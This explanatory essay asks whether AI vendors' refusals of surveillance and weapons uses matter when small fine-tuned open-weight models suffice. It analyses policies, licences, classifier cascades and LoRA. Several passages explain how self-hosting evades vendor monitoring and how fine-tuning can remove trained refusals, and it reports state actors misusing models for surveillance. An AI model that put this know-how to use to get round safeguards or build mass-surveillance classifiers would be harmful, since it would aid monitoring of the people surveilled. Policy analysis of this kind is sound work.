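# Do frontier AI vendors' use restrictions matter when small fine-tuned open models are good enough?

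## Use restrictions, open models and the argument that refusal changes nothing

A government agency wants software to sort several million messages a day, marking which concern a protest, which contain a threat and which an analyst should read. The company that supplies its AI model refuses because its rules forbid monitoring people in this way. The agency can still hire readers, go to a rival company, or download a free model and run it on its own machines. If the free model sorts the messages about as well, the refusal seems to have changed very little. A common objection to such refusals is that they usually change little for this reason.

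Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Customers usually reach these models only through the vendor's servers. A use restriction is a limit a vendor sets on what customers may do with its model, and a red line is a restriction the vendor says it will not waive for anyone. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. OpenAI had signed an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems by the end of the month.

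### How vendors restrict use

Restrictions take five forms: usage policies, contract clauses, licences, trained refusals, and monitoring backed by account bans. They differ mainly in who has to notice a breach and what they can do about it.

A usage policy is a public document that applies to everyone who uses the vendor's service, and the vendor's own staff enforce it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, the company may warn a customer or slow, limit or end the customer's access. Vendors also revise these policies often. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes an annual revision, and the latest one draws on misuse the company saw over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Different terms may bind a given government agency, since Anthropic reserves the right to sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that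 customer's public mission and legal authorities."

A contract clause binds one customer, and the usual remedy for a breach is to end the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause on autonomous weapons, under which the department may not let the system direct them by itself when a law, a regulation or departmental policy calls for human control. The department writes its own policy, so on its face the clause could weaken if the department loosened that policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing. A later addition rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws," but EFF, the digital rights group, argues that the wording still leaves room for surveillance.

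Google's April 2026 contract is weaker. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That seems about right, because Google has given up the means of enforcing the restrictions.

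A licence sets the terms for copying and using a model that its developer has published for download. The developer has to find a breach before it can act on one, and only a court can enforce the licence against an unwilling user.

A trained refusal works differently. The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, so no employee has to notice them. In a letter that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) separated its restrictions on customers from these "model-level safeguards," which it designed to reduce the risk of serious harm. The safeguards work best when the request is plainly harmful, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Sorting messages is close to the worst case for them. The model receives a short text and an instruction to put it in one of eight categories, and the request may look the same whether it comes from a secret police force or a telephone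 company's complaints desk. Vendors can also loosen these safeguards for a favoured customer. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had each agreed to drop, for the Pentagon's unclassified work, safeguards that apply to their ordinary customers.

Monitoring and banning accounts fills part of that gap, because a vendor that monitors a whole account can see patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Google combines automated detection with human review and lets users appeal, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A ban probably affects a ministry with a procurement contract more than an anonymous user who can open another account. But monitoring requires access to the activity,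 and OpenAI accepts in its principles for national security partnerships that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It proposes that government overseers with the right access monitor use there, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them.

### What the current policies forbid

Three public policies cover most of the relevant use restrictions. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024 and is much shorter.

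| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent" | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization" | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Weapons | No design, production or operation of weapons, including targeting and fire control | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No clause names weapons; the nearest ones concern violence and illegal activity |
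| High-stakes decisions about people | A qualified person must review recommendations on credit, housing, jobs, benefits or immigration status; no use at all for decisions in criminal justice | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | No automated decisions with "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" |
| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some government customers | Case-by-case approval, including for national security and police work | Possible where public benefits substantially outweigh harms |

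All three policies would restrict the agency with millions of messages, though to different degrees. Anthropic's ban covers communications and the "analysis of previously collected data," so it applies even though the agency already holds the messages. The policy allows aggregated or anonymised analysis and content moderation. An agency could therefore count complaints by subject but not flag the senders for investigation, even though the instructions to the model might be nearly identical.

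People disagree about whether analysis should count as mass surveillance. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, his column for the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law. He advised Anthropic to limit its red line to the covert acquisition of data and not to restrict how the government handles data it acquired lawfully. Under that reading, the agency could have its sorting software if it had obtained the messages lawfully. Anthropic's published policy is broader and covers analysis too. That seems to better fit the concern Anthropic gave in February, that AI could assemble scattered records, many of them legally bought, into a picture of a person's whole life.

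OpenAI leaves more to its own judgment. Its usage policies bar all "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval," and the partnership principles describe what it will not approve. They define the surveillance it rejects as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring," and certain abuses, such as retaliation against people who exercise lawful rights. A programme with a legal basis and some limits might be approved. On weapons, OpenAI does not rule out work on targeting, and says that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." Two vendors can both announce a red line against autonomous weapons and mean different things by it, so judging what a refusal achieves has to start with the exact use the vendor refused.

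### Open weights, fine-tuning and self-hosting

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. A fairly short program uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. When the developer keeps the file on its own servers, customers send in text and get text back, and the developer can log the traffic, block a request or close the account. When the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it without the developer's servers. "Open-weight" is more accurate than "open-source" because the developer may still keep the training data and training code secret.

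Self-hosting means running such a model on one's own or rented machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The agency might take twenty thousand messages that its analysts have already sorted and train the model until it sorts new ones the same way. In practice, whoever has the fine-tuned model's file controls it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals, even when the user isn't trying to remove them.

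Self-hosting removes most of the five forms of restriction, leaving mainly the licence. The agency has no account that anyone could close and no supply contract with the developer, and it can train the model to stop refusing.

Vendors also try to restrict the use of their models to train other models. Good training examples are expensive, so an agency might have a frontier model label the messages and then train a small model on the labels. Anthropic forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorisation. OpenAI forbids the use of its models to supply labels, scores or rankings for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services." An agency that took this shortcut would break these rules as well as the ones on surveillance. How much the rules hamper an agency depends on how much labelled data it already has. An office that has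 employed human readers for ten years has plenty of sorted messages and doesn't need Claude to label more.

Government buyers had reasons to want open weights before any vendor refused them anything. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several for the Pentagon. The department could run an open model on its own infrastructure without first certifying an outside developer. Contractors could retrain the model on classified data, and several firms could compete to maintain it, whereas a closed model ties the buyer to one supplier. The brief dates from when GPT-4 was a leading closed model, and it calls its evidence preliminary. Still, some agencies would presumably have moved to self-hosted models anyway, so for them a refusal affects the timing at most.

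### Licences, and why they are hard to enforce

Some developers publish weights under licences that limit use. Meta's licence for its Llama models is the best known. The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, forbids military and espionage uses, among many others, and a separate term requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a set of medical models, some of them downloadable. Its prohibited uses include "automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being," listed under a heading about misleading content.

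Other developers use general software licences with no such limits. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds terms on patents and on marking changed files. Neither licence restricts what the work is used for, so a secret police force that reads people's mail with an Apache-licensed model has not broken the licence, even if it has broken other laws. Many strong open-weight models use these licences. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT in January 2025, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache. OpenAI published two open-weight models under Apache in August 2025, and an agency it had turned away as a customer could still download the smaller one, which has about 21 billion parameters.

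Even a strict licence is hard to enforce once the weights have been downloaded. The developer may know who downloaded them, but people pass copies on, and the developer can't see how a self-hosted model is used. If it does discover a breach, it has to sue, and may have to prove that a heavily fine-tuned model descends from its own. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. Enforcement is harder still against governments. In the United States a copyright owner can sue the federal government for money but cannot get a court order to stop the use, and a foreign army is unlikely to respond to a lawsuit. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for intelligence work. Meta correctly replied that its policy forbade such use, but the researchers still had the model. The same month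 Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, so its restriction on military use was not absolute.

A licence can still deter a company that has lawyers and auditors and could lose customers. A bank or a listed defence contractor may well avoid a model whose terms forbid its business, but it can choose from many other models with permissive licences.

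### The objection, premise by premise

Stated carefully, the argument that refusal changes nothing runs as follows.

1. The use needs a certain level of capability, C.
2. An open-weight model reaches C.
3. The buyer can afford to run that model at the volume the use requires, and has the staff to operate it.
4. If the vendor refuses, the buyer will go ahead with that model.

Therefore the vendor's refusal changes little.

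Each of the four premises is a claim about a particular use and a particular buyer, so all four might hold for message sorting and fail for a drone. To test them, someone has to describe the task closely enough to determine C, the capability threshold, which is the lowest performance at which the buyer would run the programme. They then have to measure whether an open-weight model reaches C, work out the cost of the full volume, and estimate what the buyer would have done if refused. The last step is easy to skip. When the Pentagon lost Claude, it signed with OpenAI, another frontier vendor, so an argument about small open models does not describe that choice.

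That episode also shows that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. The substitute is whatever the buyer uses after a refusal, which may be a rival frontier model, older software or a large team of clerks. Proving that no open-weight model reaches C would therefore defeat this argument for the objection, but it would not be enough to show that the refusal mattered.

The claim that refusal changes "little" also needs care, because a substitute can be good enough for the job and still perform worse. One that barely meets the threshold may delay a programme by six months and make twice as many mistakes. In surveillance, some of those mistakes involve flagging innocent people, so a less accurate programme is not automatically less harmful.

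The most common mistake is probably to confuse large open models with small ones. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion, which at one byte each take up about 670 gigabytes, far more than any single server chip of its day could hold. A small model, here one of up to roughly 30 billion parameters, needs about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 15 if the user compresses each parameter to half a byte, so it fits on one server chip or a good workstation. The claim that an open model can do a task therefore needs different evidence from the claim that a small fine-tuned model can. The premise about capability is easier to defend for a large model, and the premise about cost is easier to defend for a small one. An argument that combines the large model's accuracy with the small model's running costs describes a system that nobody can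 buy. Success on one task also does not carry over to the next. A small model that has learned to sort messages from twenty thousand examples may be useless at deciding what to do about them, so a buyer who wants it to do both has to test it on each task.

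## Describing the use and deciding how good is good enough

Evaluators need to break a broad use such as "surveillance" into tasks before they can test a model on each one. Programmes that process large amounts of text about people mostly follow the same steps. Someone collects the material, transcribes or translates it, sorts it into categories, works out which records concern the same person, summarises what is left and decides what to do. These steps need very different capabilities, and some don't need a language model.

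### From a use to its tasks

Organisations usually collect data with ordinary software or buy it, so a model vendor's refusal barely hinders this step. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how US agencies buy records of people's movements and associations from data brokers without a warrant. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a group aligned with the Chinese government used other tools to extract chatter from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude only to analyse it.

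A shortage of translators used to limit how much an agency could analyze. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagines a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects, and notes that an agency would save that person for its most important targets. Models have loosened that limit. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, host Patrick McKenzie judged that models can tell a message about a plot from one about flowers for a mother. An agency might then send the most interesting 0.1% of messages to a human translator. He offered no measurements, but the standard seems right, since a clumsy translation may be good enough to decide what to read next even if it would be useless in a trial.

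Small fine-tuned models are best suited to sorting items into fixed categories. Linking records can be much harder. According to Just Security, older systems matched records that shared a name or a telephone number, but language models can also match people by what they write and how they write it.

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) tested several of these tasks separately and found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was close to the frontier on some parts of surveillance and far behind on another. K3 linked social media accounts about as well as the frontier models when the clues were plentiful, but fell behind when they were sparse. The posts in that test were synthetic, so the scores are only suggestive. K3 also sorted people into categories about as well as two of Anthropic's strongest models. It did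 much worse at working out where a photograph had been taken, with a median error of 385 kilometres against 37 for the best Claude model. When the task used text instead of photographs, the gap nearly disappeared, at 26 kilometres against 20.

Summaries and decisions are harder to score than categories. Wrong categories are easy to count, but a single error in an otherwise accurate summary can seriously harm someone. The description of the use should therefore state what each step passes to the next and whether a person checks it.

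### Building the system and running it

A strong coding model saves a lot of skilled labour in writing and repairing a monitoring system's software, which takes weeks. The system then has to read every item, every day, for years, and a much weaker model may be enough for that.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) documents this division. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably from China. One had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that looked for online calls to protest. The model listed most often in the code for doing the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had deployed the tool. Anthropic found the same arrangement in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build an interception platform that runs on local models.

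People who object that a small model is good enough usually mean good enough to run the finished system. A small model may be able to do that but not to build the system, since an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor substitute for a software team. If the vendor refuses to help during building, the buyer loses engineering help but may replace it with programmers or another vendor's model. Once the system works without the vendor's model, closing the buyer's account no longer stops it.

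### The threshold depends on who pays for mistakes

The capability threshold, C, depends on how much error the buyer will tolerate, and the best score on a leaderboard says little about that.

Two measures describe the errors. Recall is the share of relevant items that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Suppose a correct flag is worth *b* to the buyer and a wrong one costs the buyer *c*. Acting on the flags pays when precision, P, satisfies P × b > (1 − P) × c, which rearranges to:

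P > c / (b + c)

If a correct flag is worth $5,000 to an agency and a wrong one costs it $5 of an analyst's time, the agency breaks even at a precision of about 0.1%. If each wrong flag leads to a failed court case that costs $50,000, it needs about 91%. The technology and the harm to the wrongly accused person could be identical in both cases, because *c* includes only what the buyer pays. (The formula ignores fixed costs, and a system that misses nearly everything may not be worth running at any precision.)

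Some institutions face few consequences for false flags. Just Security notes that an analyst may reasonably fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one, and that watchlist placement is nearly impossible to challenge. Such an office can accept a classifier with more false flags than a prosecutor would tolerate.

Some evidence suggests that models below the frontier are good enough in practice. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) pointed out that every surveillance case Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved the newer Fable or Mythos models. This is weak evidence, since price or stricter safeguards may also have kept these users away from the newer models. Still, people evidently found the weaker models useful enough to build daily work around them.

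### Finding 1,000 posts among 100 million

High precision is hard to achieve when targets are rare. Suppose an agency reads 100 million posts a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 posts, are relevant. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant posts.

The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 relevant posts. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000, or about 1 million. Precision is 900 out of roughly 1,000,900 flagged posts, or about 0.09%. An analyst who opened flagged posts at random would read about 1,100 for each relevant one.

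In general, if π is the share of relevant items, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, F matters most. In the example, perfect recall would add only 100 correct flags, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900,000 wrong ones. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 irrelevant posts.

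The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap model reads everything and passes a small share to a stronger model or a person. Suppose the second stage has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. It keeps 90% of the 900 correct posts, or 810, and 1% of the million wrong ones, or about 10,000, so precision rises to about 7.5%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer defences, explains that each independent stage multiplies the odds that a flagged item is relevant by R/F. Here R/F is 90, so the odds rise from about 1:100,000 to 1:1,100 after the first stage and 1:12 after the second.

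### How a cascade divides the work

*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes a common design with two cut-off scores. A cheap model, either a small language model or an even lighter classifier trained for one question, scores every item. It settles the items above the upper cut-off or below the lower one, and the rest go to a stronger model. Choosing the cut-offs takes care. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) reports that some earlier methods frequently delivered precision below 65% when the user had asked for 90%.

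The first stage can be even cruder. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the filter, about 2% of the total.

A cascade cannot recover what its first stage discards, as *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) states for software that looks for security holes. In the example, the second model never receives the 100 relevant posts that the first model missed, so a better second model would not recover them. Designers therefore tend to set the first stage to pass on anything doubtful, and most of what the second stage reads is then false alarms. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) found that 85% of the images passed on in cloth inspection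 were false alarms, so the load would hardly have fallen if defects had been rarer. The agency's second stage would likewise receive about a million posts a day whether 1,000 of them were relevant or only 10.

A frontier model in such a system might therefore process only 1% of the posts. If the vendor refuses the buyer, the buyer needs a substitute only for that 1%, and may be able to afford a large open-weight model or many clerks to handle it.

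### Models tend to make the same mistakes

The 7.5% figure assumes that the two language models make independent errors, which is rarely true. Both may misclassify a post that quotes a threat to condemn it, for example. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that when a model wrongly labelled a post as a violation, human experts typically judged the post borderline. A second model will probably have trouble classifying many of the same posts.

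Shared difficulty may be only part of the explanation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Similar training plausibly explains much of the rest. Better models do not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

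Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula needed to correct the example. If two models have false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of irrelevant items that both flag is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 1%, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ. The first term is so small that even a slight correlation makes the second much larger. The table applies the same correlation to the models' misses, which slightly raises the number of correct flags.

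| System | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Two stages, independent errors | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Two stages, correlation 0.01 | 811 | 20,000 | 3.9% |
| Two stages, correlation 0.25 | 833 | 257,000 | 0.32% |
| Two stages, correlation 0.36 | 842 | 366,000 | 0.23% |
| Second stage copies the first | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

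A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a test, yet it halves the precision. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.25 for models' written answers and 0.36 for readings of the internal activity of models from the same family. Their models judged true and false claims and made far more errors than 1%, so these rows are illustrations, not forecasts. They do suggest that a real second stage might improve precision by a factor of three or four, compared with more than eighty in the calculation that assumes independence.

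Buying the second model from another company may help less than expected. In the same study, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of the internal readings from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. Asking one model twice is worse, and *Agentic Security* calls this "one detector with extra latency." A second stage probably helps most when it uses different information, such as the sender's earlier posts. A human reader can supply that information, but if the reader is tired and approves whatever the screen shows, the result is close to the table's last row.

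### Where small gaps in accuracy matter

An institution that has to justify each accusation will care a lot about small differences in the false-positive rate. In 2026, for example, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker on the references in submitted papers and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. It reported a significant false-positive rate. Someone has to check each flag, because a flag amounts to accusing a named author of citing work that may not exist.

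Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested models on this task in *HALLMARK*. Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 each caught about 91% of fabricated references, but Claude wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones and DeepSeek 70%. Among 10,000 references of which 2% are fabricated, each model would find about 180 of the 200 fakes. Claude would also wrongly flag about 1,500 genuine references and DeepSeek about 6,900. A conference with volunteer reviewers might manage to check 1,500 false alarms but would surely give up on 6,900. The four small open-weight models in the study flagged more than 95% of all references, so using them would save no work. None of these models was trained for the task, though, and fine-tuning might close much of the gap.

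The same gap matters much less to an office that wants to frighten people or decide whom to look at next. Anthropic describes accounts linked to Chinese municipal police and state security that used Claude for "stability maintenance," the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. One unit produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Another user got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control," which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive talks or watching them closely. If three of the ten names were wrong, the police could still pressure the other seven, and the three wrongly named would have little chance of redress. A somewhat better model would change some of the names without making the programme much more useful to the police.

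Ranking also lowers the accuracy a model needs, because an office with time for 50 cases a day needs only a better top 50 than it had before. There must be some minimum, because if punishment were entirely random, keeping quiet would protect nobody and people would have less reason to do it. But that minimum is probably far below what a court would demand. This is awkward for vendors, because withholding a more accurate model most hurts the buyers who care about false accusations.

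### Mistakes in describing the use

People who treat surveillance as one task can end up arguing about different parts of it. Someone defending a vendor's refusal may point to photographs whose location only a frontier model can identify, while someone objecting to it may point to posts that a cheap model sorts well. Both can be right, but whether the programme works without a frontier model depends on whether the buyer needs to know where the photographs were taken.

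Using a benchmark average as the threshold is a subtler mistake. Many tests contain about as many relevant items as irrelevant ones. On such a test, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.94, but on the agency's real posts its precision is 0.09%. Accuracy is no better a guide, since a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99.999% of those posts. Averages also mix easy cases with hard ones. Kim and colleagues found in *HALLMARK* that most models caught nearly all the crude fabrications, while real titles with a word or two changed were among the hardest to catch. Rewording the instructions alone moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A useful test therefore needs the buyer's own mix of items and the exact instructions the buyer will use.

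Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in one language. There is far more training text in English than in Uyghur or Bambara. Suppose 5% of the agency's posts are in a language for which the false-positive rate is 10% instead of 1%. Overall accuracy falls only from 99% to about 98.5%, but that language now produces about a third of all wrong flags. An agency that faces no consequences for wrong flags may not mind, but one whose main targets speak that language may care a great deal and find a stronger model hard to replace. The group that monitored the WhatsApp groups was trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, and its operator knew no Arabic. According to Anthropic, Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived, which is much harder than sorting posts.

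## Testing whether a small fine-tuned model is good enough

An agency that is considering replacing a frontier model has to compare the small model with the capability threshold, C, to find out whether the programme can run at all. It also has to compare the small model with the frontier model that the vendor has refused to supply, to find out how much quality the agency loses because of the refusal. Most published studies report only the comparison with a frontier model, which doesn't show whether a small model is good enough. A small model may perform worse than the frontier model and still meet C, or perform better on a task where neither model meets it.

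### Setting up a fair test

An agency that wants to sort several million messages a day into eight categories first writes a label scheme, which defines each category and settles borderline cases, such as whether a joke about a riot counts as a threat. Two analysts then sort the same few hundred messages separately. If they agree on only 85% of them, a model that agrees with each analyst 85% of the time is roughly as good as another analyst.

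The agency then collects sorted messages and keeps some out of training as a test set. The test messages should come from later dates than the training messages. During a protest, thousands of people may send near-copies of one text, so a random split would put copies in both sets and the model could score well by recognising them. Training on messages from January to April and testing on those from June is closer to the real job, which is to sort messages written after the model was trained.

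The test set also has to be large enough to support the claim. The earlier search for rare posts needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 111,000 for half its flags to be correct. If a model flags none of *n* irrelevant posts, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The agency would therefore have to test its model on about 333,000 irrelevant posts, without one false flag, to show that it meets the required rate. The studies described below use between 100 and about 9,000 test items, so none of them could show that a model is accurate enough for such a search.

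After fine-tuning the small model, the agency runs it and several frontier models on the same test. The frontier models' instructions should include the full label scheme and some worked examples, because the agency would have included them as a customer. The agency then repeats the test on data that differs from the training data, such as messages about a new event, in another dialect, or with the most obvious words removed.

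### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and takes far more memory than running the model. Most of the projects described here use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters.

A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the data as it passes through each layer. Take one such matrix, W, with k rows and d columns. LoRA replaces it with

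W′ = W + BA

where B has k rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r, called the rank, is a small number such as 16. The product BA is a grid of the same size as W, but training changes only A and B. As Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, sets out, the number of trainable parameters falls from kd to r(d + k).

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has kd = 16,777,216 parameters. A rank-16 addition to it has r(d + k) = 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, about 0.8% as many. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in the protest-monitoring code, rank-16 additions to all the main matrices in its layers total about 42 million parameters.

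For a small buyer, the saving in memory matters most. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes for each parameter they adjust, so full fine-tuning of that model takes about 128 gigabytes. LoRA needs less than one gigabyte on top of the frozen model, and a variant called QLoRA compresses the frozen parameters to about 4 gigabytes. Even with working memory added, the job fits on one good graphics card. The finished addition is a file of about 84 megabytes, so an agency could keep one for each task and swap them on the same base model.

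Cersosimo tuned five models in this way, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, using one modest server card. On 108 held-out multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for the largest model and by less than 6 for the smallest, so a very small model may start with too little ability for fine-tuning to improve it much. The gains are probably overstated, because a script built the 1,085 questions from only 158 distinct stems, and versions of the same stem very likely ended up in both the training and the test set.

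The agency should test the exact file it plans to run, because compressing a model can lower its accuracy. Licardo and Tanković (2025), in *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to turn shoppers' requests into structured instructions for a shopping cart, which raised its accuracy from 82% to 99%. One version compressed to 4 bits per parameter kept the 99%, but a 4-bit version in another format fell to 89% and a 3-bit version to 60%.

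### Sorting posts and extracting relations

A buyer may not need many labelled examples to fine-tune a small model. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, tested eight models on eight sorting tasks. The specialised small models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match or beat general large ones, although tasks with only two categories needed significantly more. That average dates from February 2024. A small model would need more examples to match a stronger frontier model, and on some tasks it might never do so. Even if the average were now 2,000, an agency with 20,000 sorted messages would have plenty of examples.

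Huynh and Pham (2026) compared more recent models in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*. They had each model identify whether a Reddit post came from a forum about anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicide. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model, on about 10,000 posts, but gave the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 only an instruction. They also trained several older kinds of classifier, including MentalBERT, a 110-million-parameter model that can choose between categories but can't write text. The table gives F1 scores for the anxiety category on the original posts and on the same posts with the names of the conditions deleted.

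| Model | Original posts | Names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.846 | not tested |
| MentalBERT, tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.781 | 0.632 |

On the original posts, the tuned Qwen model narrowly beats GPT-5.6 Luna and loses to Claude Sonnet 5, so whether a small model appears to match the frontier depends on which commercial model is tested. The gap between Qwen and Luna is also small enough to be chance, since the commercial models sorted a sample of 5,000 posts and the others sorted all 9,167. In addition, about 15% of Luna's answers matched none of the four permitted labels, and the study counted those as wrong. A buyer could probably fix much of that with better instructions.

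The second column is more worrying for anyone who relies on the tuned Qwen model. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a related word, and when those words were deleted, the model identified only 42% of the anxiety posts. Huynh and Pham suggest that fine-tuning on such posts made the model rely on the keyword. That can't be the whole explanation, because MentalBERT was trained on three times as many of the same posts and its performance fell only half as much. Deleting words also leaves sentences that nobody would write. Still, the result is a good reason to test on shifted data. It also shows that the buyer has other options, since MentalBERT is far smaller than Qwen and stayed within two points of Luna on the altered posts.

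Small models did better still in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026), which tested relation extraction. The task is to read a passage and name how two people, places or organisations in it are connected, such as employer and employee. An intelligence office would use the same skill to build a chart of someone's contacts. On general texts such as news and Wikipedia, a tuned Qwen model with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.83, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

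The gap is large, but much of it may come from the fine-tuned models having learned the rules of the test. The commercial models worked from a minimal prompt, although the study also had a prompt format that listed the permitted relations. A real customer would surely supply that list. Datasets also have conventions, such as whether living in a city counts as coming from it, and a model learns these from training examples. RoBERTa, an older model that only classifies, also beat both commercial models after training on the same kind of data, so Christou and Tsoumakas credit the training rather than any special strength of small language models. For fiction, the lead was widest on a collection labelled by GPT-4o, so a high score there measures agreement with GPT-4o, whose labels may be wrong.

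An agency, though, mostly needs the model to learn its conventions. It wants messages sorted the way its analysts sort them, and a model may learn that better from thousands of their past decisions than from any instruction. The evidence for simple sorting and extraction therefore favours the objection. With a decent number of labelled examples, a small model usually comes within a few points of a frontier model and sometimes beats it.

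### Small models that use tools

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia extended the case to the more complicated work of AI agents, systems in which a model works through a job in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. They argued that most of an agent's calls to its model are narrow and repetitive, and that small models are capable enough for those calls, suit them better and cost less. A large model would then need to handle only the few calls that require open-ended reasoning. They estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three existing agents, but they based these estimates on judgement, not tests.

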